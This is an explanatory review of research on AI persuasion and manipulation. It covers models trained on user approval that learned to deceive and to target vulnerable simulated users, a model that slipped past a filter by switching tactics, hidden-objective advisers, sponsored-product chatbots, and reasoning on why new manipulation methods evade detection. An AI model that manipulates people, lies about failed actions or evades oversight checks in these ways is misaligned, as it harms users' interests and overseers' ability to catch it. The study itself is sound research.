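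This is good evidence against the fear that a short profile lets a chatbot find the words a particular voter can't resist, but weaker evidence about tailoring in general. Every chatbot in the study could read what the participant typed and adapt to it, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile added to a live conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than a single written message, but that may be partly because the chatbot adapted and partly because it said more. The profile also consisted of nine survey answers, not a long history with one person. Teeny points out that people often write to a chatbot as though to a confidant, and that it could prompt them to reveal more. Tailoring based on such disclosures might have a larger effect, or it might put people off.

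An older result concerns a different part of tailoring, learning whom to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn a thumbs up from users. Language models played the users, who wanted a booking, advice on a risky choice, a talk about politics or something like therapy. The main persuader was a small Llama model with ordinary safety training, and it behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings.

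In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence. When all of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. The researchers then had only 2 per cent of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and normal advice to everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart by background details suggesting, for example, that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the therapist. The result held even when the details did not mention gullibility. Nobody had told the model to look for vulnerable people. It learned to treat the groups differently because doing so earned the most approval.

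The tactics, which included flattery, lying and leaving out bad consequences, were old. Training can replace one tactic with another, as the booking setting showed. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. A filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so training still rewards any that it misses.

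No real person took part in these experiments, so they show that selective targeting can arise from ordinary rewards, but not that it works on humans. Williams and colleagues argue, fairly, that repeatedly deploying such models on people would be costly and possibly unethical.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since rewarded models directly for shifting a receiver's beliefs. After training, the models used over 25 per cent more distinct misaligned strategies per game and fabricated things more than four times as often. The strategies given as examples, making up evidence and coercing belief, are again familiar. Combining penalties for such behaviour with guidance on honest persuasion gave the best balance between persuading and avoiding misconduct, though the researchers found that balance difficult to achieve.

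AI systems can therefore learn whom to target, at least among simulated users. With real people, the measured benefit of tailoring a message to a person's profile is small, and there is still no swap test of richly tailored conversations.

### Tactics that a machine found first

The closest AI has come to discovering a new method is in games that involve no argument. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on the records of 484 people playing a simple game, until it could predict their choices. A second network, the adversary, was trained against the first. The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 real people.

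In the game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary's task was to make the player prefer one square, fixed in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward only the target. Players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent one might expect when rewards are equal.

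The researchers watched simulated games and worked out how the adversary did this. It assigned rewards to the unwanted square mostly when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player usually missed them. Some simulated players tended to go back to the target square after trying the unwanted one and getting nothing. The adversary used up the unwanted square's rewards when these players were likely to go back.

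In a second game, the player could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings paid back generously in the early rounds and then sharply cut the payments. In the third game, players had to press a key for most signals but not for a few rare ones. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by rearranging when the rare signals came.

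The adversary found these tactics without being programmed to use them, and the scientists learned of them only afterwards. But each tactic was easy to describe once someone had looked, and for centuries confidence tricksters have built trust before exploiting it. The adversary also controlled the rewards, which a chatbot giving advice normally does not.

The results also suggest that a tactic learned by training against a poor substitute for people may lose most of its effect when the target changes. The adversary steered its imitation player to the target square 76 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than it steered real people. Another adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm, steered the imitation of human players there only 58 per cent of the time.

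More recent work has applied the approach to something closer to advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin modelled how people respond when an AI recommends an answer and shows how much each fact about the case counted. They then used software to find explanations that would push people towards chosen answers. In one task, participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The software kept the recommendations the same but altered the explanations to encourage a yes for men and a no for women. Across the study's tasks, the altered explanations made participants' decisions less fair, and participants generally noticed nothing odd.

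Here the software was searching through patterns of numbers, where human persuaders have little tradition to draw on. Images are a more extreme case. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that slight alterations designed by software to confuse machine vision can also shift people's judgements of a picture, though far less than they shift a machine's. No illustrator would think of most of these changes. This is reason to suspect that people have sensitivities nobody has catalogued, but a weak effect on how someone classifies a picture does not show that similar methods could change how they vote.

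### Looking for unfamiliar methods in conversations

If chatbots argue using a method of persuasion that people do not know, it should appear in their conversations. Most researchers look for strategies they have listed in advance, but Chen and colleagues tried to derive the list from the conversations.

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini small batches of conversations from pairs of conditions, such as GPT-5 with a plain instruction and GPT-5 with an instruction to inform, and asked what might explain the difference in persuasiveness. They repeated this with fresh batches, kept the explanations that came up consistently and merged similar ones. This left ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated conversations on each from 1 to 5. A human assistant checked 100 of the rated conversations. The assistant's ratings agreed with the model's to some extent on all ten strategies, but less well on hedging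 and on presenting the discussion as joint problem-solving.

The other eight were asking about the user's situation, answering her earlier points, offering compromises, affirming her feelings, suggesting actions, rebutting her, citing evidence and appealing to moral values. A canvasser or a salesperson would know them all. Conversations rated higher for suggesting actions had larger shifts in opinion (about 0.38 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of rating), and those rated higher for rebuttal had smaller shifts (about 0.33 points). These links hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and instruction, so neither just reflects one model being better than another. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

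The ten familiar labels are weak evidence that the models used no unfamiliar tactics. GPT-5 mini learned its vocabulary of persuasion from human writing, and it is likely to give a strange pattern the nearest ordinary name. It could, for example, label a new way of winning someone's confidence "rapport and affirmation". Keeping only explanations that recur would discard a tactic used on a few susceptible people, such as the 2 per cent that Williams and colleagues' model targeted. Comparing models with one another would miss any tactic they all use. The human check could show that the ratings suited the categories, but it could not reveal a missing category.

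Researchers could look for unknown methods of persuasion by training one model to predict changes of opinion from the full text of a conversation, and another to predict them from only its length, claims and known strategies. If the first model did much better on new conversations, something other than these features would be helping to persuade people. It might just be clear prose or well-chosen facts, so researchers would still have to isolate it and test it.

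In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, which leaves plenty of room to search for unknown methods of persuasion. Much of the remaining variation may also come from familiar methods, or just be noise, but sorting messages into known categories is a poor way to find out.

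## Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them?

Most people can't, judging by the few experiments in which researchers asked them. The AI systems in these experiments mostly used methods any salesperson would know. A minority of participants noticed, but there is little evidence that noticing protected them.

Many studies of manipulative AI found that a chatbot changed people's choices, but they did not measure whether those people noticed the manipulation. Some may have noticed it and been influenced anyway, just as a customer may see through a sales pitch and still buy.

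### Recognising that the source is an AI

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum bans AI-generated comments. The researchers read each reply before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

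Some of the AI accounts claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users can award a "delta" to someone whose argument shifts their view. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. The researchers' draft paper put this at three to six times the human rate, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

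Nobody in the community flagged the accounts during those four months, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). This is only limited evidence that users couldn't tell, because the researchers were measuring influence and never asked users whether they suspected an AI. Someone who did suspect one may have scrolled past without reporting it. The experiment does show that an AI could take part in a well-moderated forum under false identities for months without anyone flagging it.

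The users had not agreed to be studied. The moderators called the project "psychological manipulation", and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that Reddit was sending the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable. According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but would not block publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

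The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving any unwitting users. That is a much better way to measure persuasion, but it can't show whether people in an ordinary discussion notice an AI. Volunteers know someone is studying them, which may put them on their guard.

Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the damage to the forum and asked whether people there would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, a real survivor of abuse who describes her experience may find that nobody believes her. False alarms like this would probably be common once people know that bot accounts exist.

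Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with debaters and canvassers, did not ask participants whether their partner was an AI. Most people took part in several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones. Their experiments therefore cannot show how often people knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. When asked who wrote it, 31 per cent of the group given no information about the author thought an AI had, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The study had no human-written messages for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 31 per cent who were right were guessing.

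### Does an AI label protect people?

Gallegos and colleagues told one group that the message they read came from an expert AI model, told another that it came from a human policy expert, and gave a third no label. Of those told it came from an AI, 94.6 per cent believed the label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no measurable difference. People who saw it shifted 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. The AI label also did not affect how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

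People who knew the source were about as easy to persuade as people who didn't. It is unclear whether this shows that people fail to resist manipulation, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand and the messages relied on evidence and logic. Readers who find good evidence convincing have no obvious reason to reject it after learning that a machine compiled it.

The label's wording may also have weakened its effect, since "expert AI model" implies that the source is competent. The researchers chose policies on which few people had strong views, and they collected the data in 2024, when public attitudes to AI may have been different. They warn that a label could matter more if AI begins to imitate personal, human-like appeals. The Reddit accounts had already done this. An argument about student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but testimony from a rape victim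 who doesn't exist is worthless, so an honest label would probably have removed much of those accounts' influence.

Labels have had more effect on AI-generated images than on arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that people who saw a label on an AI-generated image believed its central claim less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). They were also somewhat less inclined to share the post. The effect may be larger for images because an image often serves as evidence that something happened, and learning that software made it removes that evidence.

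Labeling content as AI-generated may also lead people to discount honest content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or written by a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label weakened messages correcting false health claims, although strong arguments partly made up for it. In another study it describes, with 554 participants, talking to a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues also found some resistance among older people, who responded less well to messages meant to inform them accurately when these were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human.

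Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when only some false news stories carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false stories without one. If AI labels worked the same way, a manipulator's unlabelled messages would seem more human because conscientious users labelled theirs.

### Recognising a hidden aim

Two studies put people in nearly the same position as the supplement customer and recorded whether they became suspicious.

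Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an adviser built on GPT-4o. Some participants dealt with purchases and others with emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a nonexistent product and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. For emotional problems, they included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

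Participants rated the options before and after a conversation with one of three randomly assigned advisers. The first was neutral and tried to serve the user, the second had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and the third had a hidden objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Decisions | Adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Found the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
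|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden objective | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't. On these figures, a hidden objective multiplied the odds of switching to a harmful option by about four in the financial decisions and five in the emotional ones. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8 per cent for the neutral adviser, which would make the financial increase about threefold.) People were also much less likely to switch to the good option. In the financial decisions, they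 did so in 31.7 per cent of cases with the neutral adviser and about 5 per cent with either manipulative one.

Sabour and colleagues infer from the high helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but the ratings are only indirect evidence of this. A person can find an adviser useful and still think it is trying to sell them something, as people often do with estate agents.

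The last column is a better measure of detection. It shows how many participants brought up ulterior motives without being asked, though others may have been suspicious and not mentioned it. Almost nobody accused the neutral adviser, which suggests that participants were responding to something the manipulative advisers did. In the emotional decisions, though, the differences between advisers were small enough to be due to chance.

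In the financial decisions, people were about twice as likely to suspect the adviser with a list of tactics as the one with only a hidden objective, but it did not lead more people to harmful choices. Deliberate tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it work better. The groups were small, though, with fewer than 40 people in each, and about 11 people suspected the adviser with tactics, compared with 5 for the other.

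The shares for whole groups don't show whether suspicion protected those 11 people, since the suspicious participants might have chosen well while the others chose worse. Researchers would need to compare the choices of suspicious and unsuspicious participants, and the groups were too small for that to show much. Participants were also playing a role in an invented situation. With their own money at stake, they might have been warier, or they might have had more reason to want reassurance.

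### The sponsored bookshop

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test and asked participants directly about steering. The 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one they expected to receive. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

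Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models. In the first version, the chatbot displayed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In the third, it had the same instructions, but people were warned in advance that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. In the fourth, it had instructions to persuade people subtly and conceal that it was doing so.

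After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The researchers' main measure, detection accuracy, combines the two answers. It is the share of a participant's picks that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who had noticed nothing:

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \text{share who noticed bias} \times \text{share of their picks that were right}$$

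With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent of people noticed bias and 80.1 per cent of their picks were right. Multiplying the two gives a combined figure of 17.9 per cent. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many people noticed bias in the versions for which the paper's main text reports only the combined figure.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
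|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% (calculated) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% (calculated) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | at least 35% (calculated) | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The search page barely raised that rate, while the openly persuasive chatbot nearly tripled it. The five models did not differ significantly.

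About one person in ten reported bias even when the system only changed the order of the books, and their picks were not much better than guesses. Some of them were probably suspicious by temperament. The 14.6 per cent who reported bias with the subtle chatbot is only slightly above this background level of suspicion. The study had no version without promotion, so it couldn't measure the true false-alarm rate.

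Compared with the search page, the open chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points, and 22.3 per cent of its users noticed bias. Even if all of those who noticed had followed its advice, it must have influenced at least 16 or 17 per cent of its users without their noticing. The same calculation for the subtle chatbot gives a minimum of about 4 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The true figures are probably much higher. If people who noticed bias were as likely to be influenced as anyone else, the figures would be about 30 per cent for the open chatbot and 16 per cent for the subtle one.

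The warning and labels made people more aware of the steering but did little to change their choices. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points. This could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a real fall of up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may also have thought that openly labelled advertising didn't count as bias, in which case the survey understated what they knew. The chatbot sometimes cited the label in its pitch, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

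Debriefing participants had a clearer effect. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and 30 to 39 per cent kept the book, depending on the version. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It hardly changed among people who had used the search page.

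Some people resisted once they knew the aim and could see exactly what the system had promoted. Most kept to their decision, perhaps because the chatbot had found them a book they wanted or because people dislike going back on a choice. The stakes were also low, and someone who learned that a chatbot had steered her towards the wrong medicine might react more strongly.

### Recognising the method

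The bookshop chatbot's method was fairly easy to see in the transcripts. Salvi and colleagues used a list of 11 strategies to compare its descriptions of sponsored and ordinary books. With the openly persuasive version, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books, and those descriptions were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare. More than three-quarters of the customers reported no bias, even though they had these descriptions on their screens.

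Customers may have been watching for praise of sponsored books, the obvious sign of a sales pitch, but the strategies most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book involved putting customers off the others. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to books that weren't sponsored, or gave them short, flat descriptions. Each remark would seem reasonable by itself, and a warning about a book's slow middle chapters even sounds candid, so a customer would have to compare how the chatbot treated several books to see the pattern. These associations do not prove that the strategies caused the choices, because the chatbot decided which strategies to use as each conversation went along.

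When told to be subtle, the chatbot tailored fewer of its pitches to the reader and treated the ordinary books more evenly. The share of people who noticed bias fell by about a third, but the chatbot also lost more than half of its advantage over the search page. If the same trade-off holds elsewhere, even a modest chance of discovery is useful, because a manipulator who fears being caught has to hold back. But these models were only told to be subtle. A system trained on which pitches succeed without arousing suspicion might lose less of its advantage.

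Some manipulation leaves much less to notice, because the person never sees the material that would expose it. *The Illusion of Choice* tested people who made decisions with the help of an assistant that looked up documents. The researchers planted misleading sources and instructed the assistant to slant how it presented the evidence. This cut the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, compared with up to 28 for AI agents deciding on someone's behalf. These figures don't measure whether anyone suspected the assistant.

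Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense of having been lied to, so differences in accuracy account for about a quarter of one per cent of the differences in how deceived people felt. False statements should be the easiest method of manipulation to catch, because they are visible in the text.

The measurements may partly explain this. Software extracted the claims and checked them against web searches, and any mistakes it made would have weakened the correlation. The question was also about lying, and someone who notices a wrong figure may assume it was an honest mistake. Participants might also have been more careful if they had been asked to look for falsehoods.

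A second result does not depend on what people said about their partner. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with how far opinions moved. If many people had caught the false claims and held them against the speaker, those claims should have been less persuasive than true ones, or even have backfired. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing whether suspicion protected anyone, and it shows no sign of protection.

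Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems. A customer talking to a chatbot is poorly placed to do this, since she probably turned to it to avoid doing the research herself.

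## Why might a new manipulation strategy go unnoticed?

The participants in these experiments mostly missed methods that any salesperson could have explained to them. A method that nobody has seen before should be harder still to notice. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People recognise manipulation largely by patterns they have learned, such as flattery or a false deadline.
2. A capable AI system can search for methods that fit none of those patterns.
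3. When manipulation changes a person's belief, it feels to her as though good reasons have convinced her.
4. The cases people notice are therefore mostly the failures, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The argument concerns how much reassurance people can take from not having noticed such methods. It doesn't show that they exist, and no published experiment clearly has. If successful manipulation leaves no trace, someone could mistakenly treat the lack of evidence as a sign of it, and then nothing would count against the theory. As long as people suspect manipulators more often than honest speakers, a lack of suspicion should make manipulation seem less likely. How much less depends on how well people detect unfamiliar methods.

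### How people learn to spot a tactic

Unlike most small children, most adults discount a salesman's compliments. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers want from them. A tactic has to be fairly common before many people can learn to recognize it.

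Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when people come to see something as a tactic. A remark that seemed friendly now looks like part of a pitch, and they respond to it differently. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested this with questions about what people intend to do, which hardly anybody recognises as a tactic. They describe an earlier experiment by Sherman in which 4 per cent of one group agreed to give three hours to the American Cancer Society, compared with 31 per cent of a group that had first been asked whether they would volunteer.

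Williams, Fitzsimons and Block asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a small tag below it naming a sponsor, which was a professional body (the American Dental Association or the American Medical Association) or an invented trade group that stood to profit. A week later, the students reported what they had done. A separate group had rated how much each version seemed designed to persuade them.

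| Version of the question | Perceived intent to persuade (1 to 7) | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked about this behaviour | – | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor named | 2.43 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Professional body | 3.20 | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group with something to gain | 5.89 | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The plain question changed both habits. When the question seemed to come from a fruit growers' association, students ate fatty food about as often as those who had not been asked about it. When it seemed to come from dental manufacturers, students flossed far less than those who had not been asked. The flossing result is hard to believe at face value, since it implies that naming a sponsor on a one-line question cut flossing by more than two-thirds. The students also reported their own habits. But in a later experiment in the same paper, teaching people that such questions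 influence behaviour weakened the effect, which supports the general pattern.

The question about flossing made no claim, so fact-checkers would have had nothing to object to. It influenced people while they took it for an ordinary question, which is fairly good evidence that people often fail to resist a tactic they do not recognise.

Knowing a speaker's motive may protect people against methods they have never met, which is why a hidden objective matters so much. In the experiment, the students who saw the trade group's name only needed to see who was asking and what that group stood to gain, without knowing anything about the psychology of intention questions. This protection isn't reliable, though. In the sponsored bookshop, a warning and labels made people more aware of the steering but had little clear effect on what they chose.

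Suspicion also takes mental effort. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block found that people corrected for the influence of a persuasive question only when they had enough mental capacity to spare. Someone typing replies to a chatbot that makes more than two factual claims a minute may have little spare capacity for this.

### Searching beyond what people know

In the past, when an advertiser found a tactic that worked, rivals copied it and the public learned to recognise it over some years. Advertisers also learned slowly, because sales figures arrived late and depended on many other things. An AI system that learns from every conversation gets its results immediately. It could switch to a new tactic as soon as people began to recognise the old one, so the public would always be learning about tactics no longer in use.

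Writers on AI safety were raising this concern by about 2020, and an older version of it draws on research in machine vision. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may fail badly on a picture that someone has altered to fool it. Human judgement might have similar weak points. People's values and habits of reasoning work fairly well in the situations they grew up with, but nobody has tested them on arguments that a machine has picked from millions for their effect.

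Unlike a classifier, a person can stop and reason about a strange argument, and often feels confused when reasoning and intuition disagree. Human reasoning has also coped with many situations our ancestors never faced. But reasoning and intuition can fail together. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true often finds arguments for it, and then feels no conflict that might warn her.

It is also easier to measure whether manipulation has worked than to define it. A developer who wants a chatbot to sell a supplement can check whether the customer bought it, but training a defence against manipulation requires someone to judge which example conversations manipulated people and which informed them.

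Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, is less concerned with exotic methods, guessing that fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty are enough to persuade most people. Still, one of the paper's scenarios shows how influence could be hard to notice. An assistant gives its user correct and relevant information about her daily life, which she can check herself. She comes to rely on it for questions where she can't check the answer, and lets it summarise the news for her. Each step is sensible, since her trust rests on a real record of accuracy. If the assistant then slants the news, she has no particular reason to suspect manipulation.

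Barnes estimated a 30 per cent chance that such an assistant would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. The estimate was 15 per cent for a far stronger persuader, which people would choose to trust over all other sources for several days after one conversation, even though they knew it might be lying. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up".

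A chatbot can also manipulate people by choosing between honest messages. Suppose the supplement chatbot drafts 20 replies that a fair-minded adviser might have written, then sends the one most likely to favour B. The reward models in the persuasion experiments worked in much the same way. The reply looks reasonable to the customer and to a regulator reading the transcript, because neither sees the 19 that the chatbot discarded. Over a long conversation, the small biases add up. Someone comparing many conversations might notice that the replies favour B more often than expected by chance, but they couldn't detect this from a single exchange.

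### Why success feels like being convinced

A customer who thinks "the chatbot tricked me into believing that B is better" has mostly stopped believing it. While she still believes it, she can usually give reasons that seem good to her. She can't tell by introspection whether she found those reasons herself or the chatbot chose them to produce that belief.

Successful manipulation is most likely to go unnoticed when it changes what people believe. People who give in to nagging or a guilt trip often know what happened, because they acted without changing their minds. Others see through a pitch only later, like the bookshop customers who gave up their book after researchers explained what the chatbot was doing. People therefore notice some successful manipulation, but the cases they notice are a poor sample of all cases because they leave out those that nobody detected.

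### What a lack of suspicion is worth

A worked example shows how much this could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that one adviser in ten is manipulative, and that people have some way of checking advisers, whether a piece of software or their own suspicion. The check catches 80 per cent of manipulators who use known methods and 10 per cent of those who use a new one. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest advisers. If $c$ is the share of manipulators that the check catches, the chance that an adviser is manipulative when there has been no alarm is:

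$$P(\text{manipulative} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c) + 0.9 \times 0.95}$$

It is easier to see what happens with 1,000 advisers, of whom 100 are manipulative and 900 honest.

| | All manipulators use known methods | All manipulators use a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators the check catches | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Honest advisers it wrongly flags | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
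| Chance of manipulation after no alarm | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Chance of manipulation after an alarm | 64% | 18% |

Before the check, the chance of manipulation was 10 per cent. When the check raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 2 per cent if manipulators use known methods, but hardly changes if they use a new one. An alarm isn't much help against a new method either, because more than four out of five alarms would be false.

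Someone who knew only that the check had performed well in tests on known methods would think the risk was 2.3 per cent, when it might be 9.5 per cent. If the check led people to lower their guard, having it could be worse than having no check.

The example also shows how known cases can mislead researchers. Suppose 50 manipulators use known methods and 50 use the new one. The check catches 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. Anyone who studied only those 45 might reasonably conclude that new methods were rare, even though 45 of the 55 manipulators still at work would be using the new one.

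These conclusions depend on the assumed 10 per cent detection rate, and nobody knows the real rate. If people can judge motives well, they might detect a new method half the time. If the method resembles ordinary good advice, the rate could fall to 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, and the absence of an alarm would then be no evidence that the method wasn't being used.

### One target and many

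A check that is nearly useless to one person can still be useful to a large group. Suppose the same adviser uses the new method on 1,000 people, and each of them judges the adviser independently. If the adviser were honest, about 50 people would raise an alarm. Because it is manipulating them, about 100 do. To see whether chance could produce the extra 50, one divides them by the standard deviation, which here measures how much the number of false alarms usually varies:

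$$z = \frac{100 - 50}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 7.3$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people complain, when chance alone would produce about 50 complaints. A result that high is more than seven standard deviations above the expected number and would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. Each of the 100 might well be wrong, and the other 900 noticed nothing, but together the complaints are strong evidence that something is going on. About 170 people would be enough for a result three standard deviations above chance, but with ten people, the expected difference is only half a complaint.

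The calculation assumes that someone knows the normal rate of complaints. If honest advisers attract suspicion 10 per cent of the time, we would expect 100 complaints even about an honest one. That rate will probably change, because people may become more suspicious of every chatbot after reading about one bad one.

The calculation also assumes that people judge the adviser independently, but one widely shared post accusing the adviser could produce 50 extra complaints overnight. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to 20 online groups of 50, and complaints within each group are slightly correlated, at 0.1 on a scale where 1 means that everyone in a group does the same thing. The usual variation in the number of complaints then more than doubles, and the result drops from about seven standard deviations to about three. With a correlation of 0.3, it drops below two, which most researchers would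 treat as inconclusive.

Finally, complaints would reveal the new method only if the adviser used it on nearly everyone. The simulated therapist that learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users did so with only 2 per cent of them. If an adviser manipulated 20 people out of 1,000 and was honest with the rest, the expected number of complaints would rise from 50 to 51. Even a check that caught 80 per cent of those cases would produce about 65 complaints, which would be suggestive but not conclusive.

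Comparing what people buy or do can sometimes reveal manipulation that complaint counts miss, because it works even if nobody feels manipulated. But both methods require someone to collect the data, and the company that runs the chatbot may be the only one that has it.

A new manipulation strategy may go unnoticed if an AI adviser uses it on only one person, such as a head of government. She can't compare her decision with those of a thousand similar leaders who didn't consult the adviser. Asking her every day for a month whether she is being manipulated wouldn't help much, because her answers would not be independent. If she doesn't recognise the method one day, she probably won't the next. If the method was devised for her and is used on nobody else, there may never be a failed attempt that other people could learn from.

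The argument that manipulation could go undetected is strongest when the targets are few and powerful. A manipulator that uses a new method on millions of people risks leaving a pattern that someone could measure, but it could instead save the method for a few people whose decisions matter a great deal.

### Are people too vigilant for this?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a good reason to doubt that people learn to resist manipulation only one trick at a time. They argue that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, and communication would not have lasted. People must therefore have evolved ways of sorting good information from bad, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. These include comparing a claim with what one already believes, and judging whether the speaker is competent and means well.

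These defences are general, because a listener can reject a claim she finds implausible without being able to say what is wrong with how it was presented. Mercier has since argued that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. On this view, people who are confused or overloaded fall back on what they already thought rather than believing whatever they are told next.

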